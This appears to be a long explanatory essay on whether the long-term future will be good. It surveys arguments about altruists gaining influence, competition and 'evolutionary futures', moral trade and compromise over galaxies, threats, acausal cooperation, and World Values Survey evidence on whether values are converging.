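An optimist may not need to assume a limit on total value. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum in April 2026, Moorhouse described someone who is satisfied if their own part of the universe is as they want it and the rest contains nothing they find morally repugnant. This person could expect other people's values to guide almost the whole future and still expect it to be great, perhaps with the help of trade. Moorhouse thinks such positions may be harder to defend than they first appear, but "not totally doomed". The repugnance condition could be hard to meet, since it covers every group in every galaxy.

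Moorhouse also warned against thinking of a low-scoring future as barren, since its joy, freedom and discovery could far exceed all the good people have enjoyed so far.

Another participant, Rafael, accepted that most plausible views are fussy but questioned what follows from that. Forethought compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small island. Rafael preferred to think of society as a ship drifting through better and worse regions of the sea. If the ship will probably miss the island whatever the crew does, they might do better to improve the ship and head for a very good region that is easier to reach.

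Moorhouse replied in the discussion thread that nobody should simply maximise the chance of a great future. Giving one person all the power and hoping they choose well might raise that chance and still be a bad bet. Asking whether an action makes great futures more likely is meant as a rule of thumb for finding the action with the highest expected value. He was also sympathetic to the worry that that action might be a desperate gamble, which people could still reject as wrong.

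He hopes the two approaches lead to similar recommendations in practice, since concentrated power looks bad under both. Rafael pointed to a difficulty that the philosopher Gerald Gaus raises in *The Tyranny of the Ideal*: the nearest good place may lie in the opposite direction from the best one, so a society would have to choose which to head for.

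## Whether altruistic values gain influence as wealth grows

If people keep different values and few futures are mostly great, the value of the future depends heavily on who ends up owning the resources. In the share model, *s* is the share of resources that people spend on what the evaluating view considers best. This share can rise without anyone changing their mind if people who already hold that view get richer faster than everyone else or spend more of their wealth on what it considers best.

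### Two stories about a good future

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes two reasons for optimism. One is that people who want the best for themselves will bargain with each other and build a world that is good to live in. The other is that some people will have altruistic values and use their influence to make the world better. Someone who believes the first might work on making governments effective and markets efficient, while someone who believes the second might try to help altruists succeed.

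Christiano suspects that altruists would create most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. In the share model, that requires *e*, the value everyone else creates with a unit of resources relative to what altruists would create with it, to be below about 0.01.

Christiano argues that natural selection need not favour selfishness, though many people expect competition to erode altruism. Suppose you want to fill the universe with happy people and I want to fill it with copies of myself. If you started creating happy people right away, I could take all the territory, so you would first gather and defend resources, just as I would, and spend them on happy people later.

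He gives two reasons why this has rarely happened so far. Animals seldom plan for distant outcomes, so they evolved short-sighted drives that happen to make them multiply. Humans also pass on their values unreliably. Children disagree with their parents, and a charitable foundation has to hire new staff, so its aims slowly drift back toward those of the people it can recruit. Machine intelligences might be able to plan far ahead and give their successors exactly the values they want. Selection would then not favour selfish aims over altruistic ones.

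One reader objected that such far-sighted agents might arrive too late, or be too inefficient to survive among other kinds of competitor. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He thought the chance that people would handle this well was more than 50%, but less than 90%. He also argued that a competitor that can't reason about the future seems weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else.

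### What very rich people would buy

Altruistic values could also gain influence within each person. Forethought expects that the people who make society's decisions after advanced AI is developed could be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. Most people want some things for themselves and some for moral reasons. Their selfish wants are usually satisfied sooner, so as they grow richer they may spend more of each extra dollar on moral aims.

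The argument can be written as a utility function,

*U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*),

where *x* is what a person spends on themselves and *y* is what they spend for moral reasons. The function *f* flattens quickly as spending rises, while *g* flattens slowly or not at all. For example, let *f*(*x*) be 100,000 × ln *x* and let *g*(*y*) be *y*. An extra dollar of selfish spending then adds 100,000/*x*, and an extra dollar of moral spending always adds 1. The person spends their first $100,000 on themselves and everything after that on moral aims.

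| Income | Spent on self | Spent for moral reasons | Moral share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $9.9 million | 99% |
| $1 billion | $100,000 | $999.9 million | 99.99% |

Someone who cares much less about morality would still give away nearly all of a very large income. If a moral dollar added only 0.1, this person would keep their first $1 million but spend 99.9% of a $1 billion income on moral aims.

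The example leaves out selfish desires that are never fully satisfied. Forethought points out that someone might consider 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, collect galaxies for the sake of owning them, or want more shrines to themselves than a rival has. As people become very wealthy, they will tend to spend a larger share of their wealth on whichever desire has the slowest diminishing returns, and that desire may not be a moral one.

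Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) works through a case of this kind. Each of ten billion people has $10,000 to divide among basic goods (*x*), simulations of themselves (*y*) and a moral good that everyone values a little (*z*). Their utility is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + 0.000000000005*z*,

where *z* is everyone's total spending on the moral good. Each person buys $400 of basic goods and spends the other $9,600 on simulations. The moral good gets nothing unless people agree to fund it together.

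Making these people a million times richer would not help, because they would spend all the extra money on simulations. The result would be the same if the last two numbers differed by only 1%, because a person who acts alone spends everything on the stronger of two linear wants.

Today's billionaires offer weak evidence about how much very rich people give away. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at an assumed real return of 5%. Forethought estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. The $50 billion figure is rough because Forethought assumes that billionaires gave about a quarter of the roughly $190 billion given in 2022 by people with more than $30 million, based on their holding around a quarter of that group's wealth.

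The 6% figure may make billionaires look less altruistic than they are. They reinvest most of their income, and Forethought suggests that giving could be 20–50% of what they spend. Some may be saving to give more later. Still, if the simple version of the abundance argument were right, richer people would give a larger share. Forethought finds very little correlation between wealth and the share people give, and within rich countries the correlation might be negative.

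People may instead give a fixed share of their money. *Moral public goods are a big deal* notes that people rarely move money from selfish to moral spending when they learn that some charities do an enormous amount of good per dollar. Someone with the utility function 95 ln *x* + 5 ln *y*, where *x* is selfish spending and *y* is moral spending, would behave this way. They would give 5% whether they had $50,000 or $1 billion, so growth alone would never raise the moral share.

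### Do patient people end up owning more?

Altruists could also gain influence by saving. Christiano argues that selection favours patience. Patient investors earn more over time, people who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and some politicians would rather shape the government of the next century than win today. He expects that, given enough time, people's preferences about their own near-term future will lose nearly all their influence.

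Suppose patient people own 1% of all wealth, earn 5% a year and reinvest all of it. Everyone else earns the same return but spends most of it, so their wealth grows by 1% a year. The patient group would own half of all wealth after about 118 years and 90% after about 175. If everyone else's wealth grew by 4.9% a year instead, reaching half would take more than 4,800 years. The calculation also assumes that heirs stay as patient as the people who left them the money, which Christiano says humans can't ensure.

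Willingness to take risks might have a similar effect. People whose wants are nearly satisfied have little reason to gamble, so they might trade distant galaxies for safe resources near Earth. Forethought therefore expects people with linear preferences to end up with most of the resources.

Neither patience nor a taste for risk makes someone altruistic. A person who expects to live for a million years could save for purely selfish reasons, and a religious movement could save to build temples across the galaxy. Forethought adds that discounting the future might be right, in which case selection would favour people who mistakenly don't discount it.

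Christiano is more optimistic because he thinks people's existing long-term preferences are mostly altruistic. If people bargain successfully, he expects a mixture of humanity's long-term interests to be perhaps 10 times worse than his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. A factor of 10 would put *F* at around 0.1 if the future is evaluated by his values and everyone following them would produce a best feasible future. He admits that he based his impressions mostly on academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

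Patient investors may also have too little time. If people make and lock in the most important decisions within the next few decades, even the investors who need only 118 years will be too late to influence them.

### Altruists and fanatics

In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) says Christiano's argument needs three premises and doubts all of them. The premises are that people who care most about the long-term future will gain disproportionate influence over it, that their values will be close to Christiano's, and that they will succeed in making the future good.

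Crawford tests the argument with the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how groups grow and shrink. If *p* is a group's share of the population, the share changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = *p*(*r* − *r̄*),

where *r* is how fast the group spreads and *r̄* is the average for the whole population. A group gains ground whenever it spreads faster than average. If the only groups are altruists who care about the long term and people who don't, and the altruists always spread faster by at least some fixed margin, their share approaches 100%. Starting from 1%, with a rate of 1.5 against 1, they make up about 60% of the population after ten units of time.

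Adding a small group of fanatics reverses the result. Fanatics, such as Nazis or violent religious extremists, can care as much about the far future as altruists do. In Crawford's example, they start at only 0.2% of the population but spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists grow from 1% to just over 20% and then shrink. According to the equation, fanatics make up about half the population when the altruists peak.

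Crawford accepts that growth rates rarely stay constant for long. Fanatical movements often spread fastest when people are afraid and want a strong group identity, so peace and prosperity might slow them down. Nazism spread rapidly in the 1930s, but Nazi Germany then lost a world war. Crawford also gives an example in which one of ten fanatical groups is always spreading faster than the altruists, but the groups take turns. Each group has a rate of 2 for a tenth of the time and 0.8 otherwise, for an average of 0.92, so the altruists overtake them all with a steady rate of 1.5.

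Altruists' influence depends on more than their numbers. They may reason better and cooperate more readily, but fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence opponents. Altruists who know how uncertain the future is may also hesitate to do anything drastic. Someone who cares only about the next few years has less reason to hesitate, and might reshape an institution for personal advantage with effects that last for centuries.

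Even if altruists controlled the future, they could fail to build AI systems that shared their values, or give those systems values that the altruists would later reject. Crawford concludes that there is no principled way to put a precise probability on the future being good. The fanatics example shows that altruists need to outgrow every rival that cares about the long term, which is much harder than outgrowing people who don't. It doesn't show that fanatics are likely to win, since Crawford chose the rates for illustration.

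### Will anyone choose the future?

Competition might also take the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an "evolutionary future".

The rise of agriculture is Assadi's main historical example. Early farmers were less well fed and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but farming produced more food from the same land. Farming societies therefore grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, without anyone deciding that humanity should farm.

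Digital minds might similarly gradually lose any trait that doesn't help them compete, if owners copy the best workers and modify them to work harder. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious. A civilisation of minds without consciousness could be immensely productive and still have no value on a hedonist view.

Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future:

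- A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but lead somewhere nobody wants.
- Separate powers could coordinate well enough to restrain themselves, as countries did when they limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
- Defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its rivals and live as it liked.

If competition is certain to decide the future when all three are missing, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as all three being missing. Someone who gives each a 50% chance of being missing, given that the ones before it are missing, gets a minimum probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Lowering each chance to about 22% lowers the minimum to 1%. But the absences are probably related, since a world too divided to form a government may also be too divided to coordinate.

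The case where defence is strong supports Christiano's claim that altruists can compete first and act on their values later. Assadi traces this idea to Carl Shulman. Suppose one civilisation wants only to expand and another wants to create happy lives, and both spread through space with self-replicating probes. An instruction to start creating happy lives once there is nowhere left to settle would take very little of a probe's memory and hardly slow it down, so the second civilisation could claim nearly as much space as the first. But its instructions would have to survive billions of years of copying, and it would have to be able to defend what it had settled.

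Assadi also raises a problem for the abundance argument. A fixed stock of resources can probably produce only a limited amount of wealth. Once wealth stops growing, the population could keep rising until most people had barely enough to live on, as they did before the industrial revolution. They would have little left for moral aims, however much they cared about them.

Assadi leaves open how good an evolutionary future would be. Competition has already produced many good things, but being able to survive doesn't make something good. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, finds it unclear whether competition or a single governing body will decide the future. He notes that competition often leads to cooperation, as in multicellular organisms and human societies, and that ending large-scale competition would probably not end suffering.

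### Could self-interest be enough?

Christiano's account of bargaining doesn't require altruists. Few people have tried to make the whole world richer, yet it has become much richer as people traded for their own benefit. If people became equally good at finding and pursuing what is best for them, the future might become mostly great in the same way.

Forethought thinks this comparison could be very misleading. Everyone can see why money is useful, but it is much harder to know what makes a life go best, and people who know may still turn it down. For example, even if pleasure were all that mattered for a person's welfare, many people might refuse to turn themselves into machines for producing it. And if nature or beauty is valuable without being good for anyone in particular, nobody has a selfish reason to create it.

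The comparison works best if value is total welfare and people learn the value of good experiences by having them, as meta-ethical hedonism implies. Even then, selfish people might be unable to have the best experiences themselves. Forethought suggests two ways around this problem. Personal identity might be loose enough for almost anyone to have those experiences, or people might stop caring about identity after reflection, which would make their selfish motives look much more impartial.

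Christiano thinks large populations are a huge source of value, but self-interest gives people little reason to create as many happy people as they could. It also doesn't ensure that new generations can be happy. He imagines a world full of minds that crave survival but feel no joy, and sees no law of nature that makes productive people happy. People might even create digital servants with bad lives because the servants were useful.

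Some good things would exist anyway because they are useful. For example, people with almost any goal will want knowledge, which may be good in itself. But Forethought compares someone who loves owning books with someone who only wants to be well read. The book lover will end up with far more books, including many they never open.

Endless selfish wants weaken the abundance argument, but they could make this route more promising. To a hedonist who adds up welfare, a galaxy full of one person's blissful copies is as good as a galaxy of equally blissful strangers. A selfish person who wanted as much bliss as possible could therefore do nearly as much good as an altruist. But if they filled their galaxy with shrines instead, the hedonist would see almost no value in it, and someone who values variety might see little in either the copies or the shrines.

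## The case that trade and compromise can replace agreement

Altruists who own little might still get much of what they want by trading with people who care about other things. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill considers this the most likely way to get close to the best future, though far from guaranteed. This path requires only that some people with power come to hold the right view and that the others are willing to trade with them.

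### A vegetarian and a donor

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty, but he eats meat because he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul gets several hundred extra dollars a year to the poor for a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost. Both think the trade makes the world better, even though neither has changed their mind about ethics.

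Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that is possible only because the parties' moral views differ. In the pure form, both sides judge the result morally better. In a mixed form, one side gains in some other way, as when Victoria pays a stranger to stop eating meat.

Even direct opponents can trade. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to campaigns on opposite sides of a gun control bill. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. This can work even if each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each would then expect the two political gifts to achieve only as much as an unopposed $500 for their own side. The deal is worthwhile if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

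Moral trade is rare today, largely because it requires two kinds of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul is keeping to his vegetarian diet, and also that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Friends can check on each other, and strangers could deposit money they would lose if they cheated. But no contract can establish what Paul would have done without the deal. Some people might even start eating meat in the hope that someone would pay them to stop. Ord doubts that moral trade could bring gains as large as those from ordinary trade, but thinks the gains could still be large.

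A trade also improves the world only by the standards of the people who make it. If there is a moral truth that nobody believes, people's trades could make things worse. Ord thinks this is unlikely because people's moral beliefs probably cluster near the truth. On a fussy view, though, a future shaped by nearly correct moral beliefs could still lose most of its value.

### Dividing the galaxies

Forethought applies the same idea to the whole reachable universe. Suppose most people think a common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can be, while a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could build its utopia in the Milky Way, and the utilitarians could fill every other reachable galaxy with whatever they think best. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, because the utilitarians would give up only one of about 20 billion reachable galaxies.

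An example with invented numbers shows how a minority could get most of what it values through trade. Suppose the utilitarians own 1% of every galaxy and the majority owns the other 99%. If the majority owned everything, 99.9% of its value would come from the Milky Way and 0.1% from all the other galaxies together, and owning a smaller share of either reduces that value proportionally. If neither group values what the other builds, the majority gets 99% of the value it would get from owning everything, and the utilitarians get 1%. If the utilitarians then swap their part of the Milky Way for the majority's part of everything else, the majority gets 99.9% and the utilitarians get almost 100%.

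A much smaller minority couldn't buy everything. If the utilitarians owned only a millionth of every galaxy, their share of the Milky Way would buy at most about a thousandth of the other galaxies, which would still be a thousand times what they started with.

The trade works because the groups value different places. Forethought lists several differences that could lead to trade even in a technologically advanced society:

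- Some groups might want star systems with planets they could live on, while others might want to preserve beautiful regions of space.
- Some might care most about our own solar system, while others might be just as happy with a distant galaxy.
- Some might want resources soon, perhaps to help people who are already alive, while others might not mind waiting.
- Some might avoid risk, while others might accept it. For example, a cautious group could sell its claim to a distant galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

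People also trade today because they disagree about what will happen, and superintelligent advice could make such trades less common. But Forethought also expects advanced AI to remove several obstacles to trade. AI could make contracts much more reliable and search for deals at very little cost.

A minority could also pay others to use their own resources differently. If most people care little about digital minds but could treat them well at low cost, the few who do care could pay the majority to do so. In the share model, this would raise *e*, the value that everyone else creates per unit of resources.

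Compromise can also be better than fighting for control. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of taking control of the future. If winning is worth 100 and losing 0, fighting has an expected value of 50 for each side. They could instead agree to remove the animals the ecologists care least about, such as many insects, and keep some of every species. If both sides value this outcome at 60, both prefer it to fighting.

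Not everyone would accept such a deal. If someone thinks the value of a mind rises with the square of the matter in it, half of all matter would give them only a quarter of the possible value. An even chance of winning all of it would give them half in expectation, so they would rather fight. Tomasik thinks such people are rare. Other people treat certain values as sacred, and offering them money can make them less willing to compromise. They may be more willing to trade one sacred thing for another.

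### Goods that satisfy two views

Two groups that want the same galaxies may still be able to share them. If one group cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Forethought calls something that serves two views at once a "hybrid good".

Suppose two groups each own one of two galaxies, and both groups' views are linear. If they work separately, each gets half of the possible value. If they fill both galaxies with a hybrid good that is 90% as good as the ideal on each view, each gets 90%. But if the hybrid is only 40% as good, both groups do better working separately.

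Even a perfect hybrid could at most double what each of these groups gets. Forethought points out that a hundredfold gain would require something nearly ideal on 100 different views at once, and doubts that such a thing would exist in most cases.

Groups that seem alike may have the least to gain from trading with each other. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both think worship is extremely important, but they worship different gods, and neither thinks anyone can worship both at once. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Although Annie and Bob have more in common with each other than with Claudia, either of them could probably make a better deal with her, perhaps by worshipping in a way that protects nature.

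Two classical utilitarians who disagree about which experience is best could be in Annie and Bob's position. If each wants to fill the universe with one precise kind of experience, a mixture of the two might be nearly worthless to both. Each would then do best to keep their own galaxies, and trade would add little.

### How much would altruists own?

If supporters of different linear views gain little from trading with one another, the value of the future on any one of those views depends heavily on how much its supporters own when bargaining begins. They can get distant galaxies for little in exchange from people who don't want them, but they have to compete with everyone else who wants them.

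Forethought's rough guess is that, at the time of bargaining, altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences, who want ever more resources, as in the whole population. For example, if one person in 1,000 is an altruist, altruists would make up about one in 100 of this group. If all altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of the whole population does.

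Suppose that everyone starts with equal wealth, and that people with linear preferences buy nearly all the distant galaxies from everyone else. If one person in 1,000 is an altruist, altruists would then own about 1% of those galaxies, ten times their share of the population. If only a fifth of these altruists hold the evaluating view, the share of resources that goes to what that view considers best (*s*) is about 0.002.

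The factor of ten could be much too low or much too high. Few people today have any wishes about distant galaxies, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. If that remained true, altruists would face little competition for them. But reflection could lead many more people to linear preferences, and great wealth could satisfy all but people's most insatiable wants, selfish or not. If everyone had linear preferences, altruists would have no advantage in buying galaxies, and their share would stay at one in 1,000.

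### Goods that everyone values a little

People with linear preferences can gain much more from trade if they all care a little about the same thing. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each of them values a galaxy full of copies of themselves 1,000 times as much as a galaxy full of happy civilisations, and doesn't care about anyone else's copies. Acting alone, each would make copies of themselves. But if they all agreed to create happy civilisations instead, each would get a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, making them 1,000 times better off by their own standards.

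The gain depends on how many people take part. If only 100 people owned galaxies, the same agreement would leave each of them with a tenth of what they could have had alone. A single dictator with these preferences would make only copies. Spreading power widely could therefore lead to a better future even if it made nobody more altruistic.

People would also have to keep to the agreement, although each would prefer to go on making copies while everyone else contributed to the civilisations. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would fail if one person refused. If 90% were enough, each person could refuse and hope that enough others would sign. People might even alter their own minds so that they no longer cared about happy civilisations, and nobody would then expect them to contribute. Forethought suspects that no voluntary arrangement fully solves this problem, so it favours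 governments that can tax people to pay for such goods. However, this would also tax people who don't value the goods at all.

A tax or contract would not help if people always gave the same fraction of their wealth to shared causes, regardless of how much good their giving did. People might also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. Someone who values benefits to their own nation 100 times as much as benefits to the world would rather pool resources with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people.

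This kind of agreement needs much less than full convergence, because people can remain mostly selfish. But what they agree to fund matters a great deal. Forethought notes that they might choose harsh punishment for wrongdoers, which it considers bad, or vast nature reserves in space, which it considers worthless. Even if everyone wanted to fund happiness, they might choose a familiar human kind that is far less valuable than the best experiences.

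### Threats

People can also gain resources by threatening to make the world worse. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he agrees, Bob will probably think the world would have been better if Alice had never existed.

Even a few carried-out threats could cancel out the gains from trade. Suppose 1% of all resources go to whatever the evaluating view considers worst, and the other 99% to whatever it considers best. If the worst use is as bad as the best is good, the future's value falls from 1 to 0.98. But Forethought points out that if bad things weigh 100 times as much as good ones, the total is negative, which would make the future worse than extinction.

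Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with the right values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to people who have no such scruples.

Laws could help, since most countries already ban blackmail and threats of violence. But it is hard to say which demands a law should forbid. MacAskill notes that Bob may legally ask Alice for money because he will be sad without it, even if this distresses her. It is also unclear whether groups with very different values would all accept and obey a law against harmful threats. Forethought says it has not studied threats in depth, and that researchers are reluctant to publish on the subject because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

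Threats matter more on some moral views than on others. Forethought gives the following verdicts on whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future. The middle column covers the case where people spend a small but meaningful fraction of resources on carrying out threats.

| Moral view | With some threats carried out | With harmful threats prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded, bads subtracted from goods, bads not much weightier | Likely | Likely |
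| Bounded, bads subtracted from goods, bads much weightier | Unlikely | More hopeful |
| Bounded, goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely, and probably zero or worse | More hopeful |
| Linear, bads not much weightier | Uncertain, and unlikely unless other views want compatible things | Much the same |
| Linear, bads much weightier | Unlikely | Still unlikely |

The hopeful conclusion about views that count goods and bads separately is hard to reconcile with how much even tiny amounts of bad matter on those views. Preventing threats would still leave other bads, such as neglect and accidental suffering, and people who hold these views would also have to pay others to prevent nearly all of them.

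Since nobody knows which view is right, Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent threats, even if this requires some sacrifice, and devoting at least a small fraction of resources to views that are easy to satisfy. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes someone who could reasonably expect a great future through trade because they and other groups can satisfy each other's values using few resources. This may be true of a person who wants one beautiful solar system, but not of someone who wants every galaxy.

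### Who bargains, and by what rules

Trade can't help a moral view if nobody with power holds it. Suppose one person in 1,000 would come to hold the right view. Ten randomly chosen rulers would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, while 10,000 would almost certainly include at least one.

On a linear view, giving everything to one random person is as good in expectation as dividing it equally, but only if nobody trades. In the Milky Way example, choosing one owner at random would give the utilitarians a 1% chance of getting everything, for an expected value of about 0.01. If everyone owned an equal share and could trade, the utilitarians would get a value of almost 1.

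Majorities can also prevent trade by banning what a minority wants. Forethought gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries ban even though some people value them highly and they are arguably not very harmful to society. A future majority might similarly ban the experiences that a minority considers best, which could leave the minority unable to use its resources as it wished even if it owned billions of galaxies.

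The outcome also depends on how people bargain. Under one standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, the two sides choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Suppose two groups with linear preferences are dividing 100 galaxies. If both would get nothing without a deal, each gets 50. If they would otherwise fight, leaving the first group with 60 galaxies, the second with 20, and 20 destroyed, the first gets 70 and the second 30.

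This rule can reward threats. If the stronger group could credibly threaten to leave the weaker one with nothing while keeping 60 itself, the division would become 80 and 20. Tomasik accepts that compromises will reflect power, even if that seems unfair, because a side that expects to gain more by fighting has no reason to agree.

Timing also matters, because compromise may be easier to reach early. If people bargained today, many might settle for a comfortable life and give up their claims to distant galaxies. Once they are rich enough to have all the comfort they want, they may care mostly about things they can never get enough of, and Forethought expects them to be much harder to satisfy. People also don't yet know what they would value after reflection, so they might agree now to follow a widely accepted method of reflection but refuse later if they learned that it favoured someone else's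 values.

Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before anyone sends the first probes to settle it. Afterwards, nobody could easily check whether distant settlers were keeping their promises, because a message from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster to its centre and back would take about 110 million years. He suggests that each region could contain a mixture of groups that keep one another in check. Even so, the settlers' values might change over billions of years, and they might no longer want to honour the original deal.

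### Bargains between agents who never meet

Some people think that agents could cooperate "acausally", meaning without ever being able to communicate or affect one another. Forethought discusses one version, evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is large enough, it may contain huge numbers of agents beyond our reach who make decisions much as we do. Our choices would then be evidence about theirs. According to evidential decision theory, we should therefore choose the action that would be the best news about the world as a whole.

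Suppose you can spend a dollar on copies of yourself or on happy civilisations. Your choice is evidence that many similar agents are probably making the same choice. You don't care about their copies of themselves, but you do value the happy civilisations they would create. A simple estimate of the benefit is the number of similar agents who share your concern for happy civilisations divided by the number who share your private aims. If a million agents share the concern and ten share the private aims, the ratio is 100,000, so cooperation is worthwhile as long as you value happy civilisations more than 1/100,000 as much as your private aims.

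This would remove the temptation to let others pay, because keeping your dollar would be evidence that they were keeping theirs. It would also give a selfish dictator a reason to fund things that many other minds value. But it works only if people accept this way of making decisions and believe that agents with different private aims decide the same way. In Forethought's analysis, the researchers disagree about how closely agents' private aims correlate with their ways of deciding, and so about how large the benefit would be. Civilisations that cooperate in this way might also mostly share a liking for survival, growth and knowledge, because these are useful for almost any purpose, though they might not be ultimately valuable.

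A bargain like this could lead minds across the universe to pursue the same aims without converging in the ordinary sense. The parties keep their different values and cooperate because it serves them. If they all valued the same things, they would have nothing to bargain about. Over time, someone who learned what many other minds had agreed to pursue might come to value it for its own sake. Until then, the cooperation would be fragile, because a dictator who stopped believing that their choices were evidence about anyone else's would go back to making copies of themselves.

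## What history and surveys show about whether values converge

Nobody can observe what people would value after a million years of reflection, but values have changed a great deal over the past two centuries, and researchers have measured some of the changes since 1981. If countries' values have grown more alike as people have become richer, better educated and more connected, that would be some evidence for convergence.

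### A common direction

The largest source of data is the World Values Survey, a series of national surveys of adults. It covers more than 120 countries with almost 90% of the world's population, according to the Center for Political Studies in *World Values Survey (WVS)*. Interviewers ask, for example, whether divorce can be justified and whether children should learn obedience. They question new people in each wave, so the results show how countries change rather than how individuals do.

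The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel map countries along two dimensions. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. According to *Exploring the Unknown* (2011), people in traditional societies emphasise family ties, deference to authority and national pride, and reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. People in secular-rational societies have the opposite preferences. The second runs from survival to self-expression values, and measures how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to relatives.

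*Measuring the Machine* (2026) quotes Inglehart's finding that these two dimensions explain 71% of the variation between societies, and gives correlations of 0.92 and 0.95 between successive waves. But countries do move across the map. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), as populations become richer, better educated and longer-lived, later generations become more secular and care more about self-expression.

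Other research suggests that societies' values have moved in a common direction. *Global Cultural Change and Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* cites an analysis in which 39 of 53 countries moved toward values such as self-expression between 1960 and 2011. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a similar trend, based on a survey that asked 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms.

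Countries' values can move in the same direction without converging. If every country moved ten points up a scale, the correlation between survey waves would be perfect, but the gaps between countries would stay the same. Inglehart expected something like this. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, quotes Inglehart's phrase "parallel trajectories" and notes that Inglehart doubted modernisation would produce a single world culture in the foreseeable future.

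Researchers also disagree about how widespread the shift is. In *Why the Future Is Democratic*, Welzel argued that younger generations' values are slowly undermining autocracy. In *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted*, Foa, Mounk and Klassen found little evidence that liberal values were rising outside existing democracies. Welzel replied in *Why the Future Is (Still) Democratic* that the generational shift toward "emancipative" values, which favour individual freedom over obedience, is global.

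### Growing differences between countries

In 2024, Jackson and Medvedev tested whether the gaps between countries' values were shrinking. They used World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2022, covering 406,185 people in 76 countries and 40 questions that appeared in every wave. They put the answers to each question on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged them within each country, and calculated the standard deviation of the country averages, which rises as countries move apart.

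Countries moved apart on 27 of the 40 questions. The standard deviation rose by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Talhelm puts the rise across all 40 questions at 28%.

Most of the divergence was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. On the seven questions with the largest increases, average answers became more permissive in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed about the same in Asia and Africa. Neighbouring countries grew more alike. Talhelm describes a similar pattern within Europe, where members of the European Union converged between 1992 and 2011 but diverged from countries outside it.

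More countries joined the survey over time, which could by itself have increased the variation. To check this, Jackson and Medvedev looked at 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries' values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but the gap did not change significantly in the 2010s. The divergence therefore seems real, but it may have slowed or stopped.

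Countries can also move apart while changing in the same direction. Between about 2000 and 2020, the average rating of how justifiable people find homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

A gap like this could be temporary. Suppose two countries both move from 0.2 to 0.8 on some question over 40 years, but one starts 40 years after the other. The gap grows from 0 to 0.6 and then shrinks back to 0. A researcher with data from only the first 40 years would see only divergence.

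Some changes don't fit this explanation. In Australia, the share of people who considered obedience an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18%, while in Pakistan it rose from 32% to 49%.

Talhelm suggests that modernisation sometimes widens differences that poverty once hid, because wealth gives people the means to act on values they already have. He expects this to apply more to attitudes than to behaviour that depends directly on money, such as having children or getting divorced. Modernisation seems to lower birth rates and raise divorce rates almost everywhere.

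If he is right, people's values could diverge further because of the enormous wealth that many longtermists expect. But his evidence is mixed. In China, the correlation between a province's history of rice farming and its collectivism, measured partly by how many people live alone, rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020. Only the 2020 correlation is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the increase is.

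One of his examples shows convergence instead. The share of people in Hong Kong who thought children should learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52%, while in Canada it fell from 53% to 47%. The two places changed in opposite directions, but the gap between them shrank from 34 percentage points to 5.

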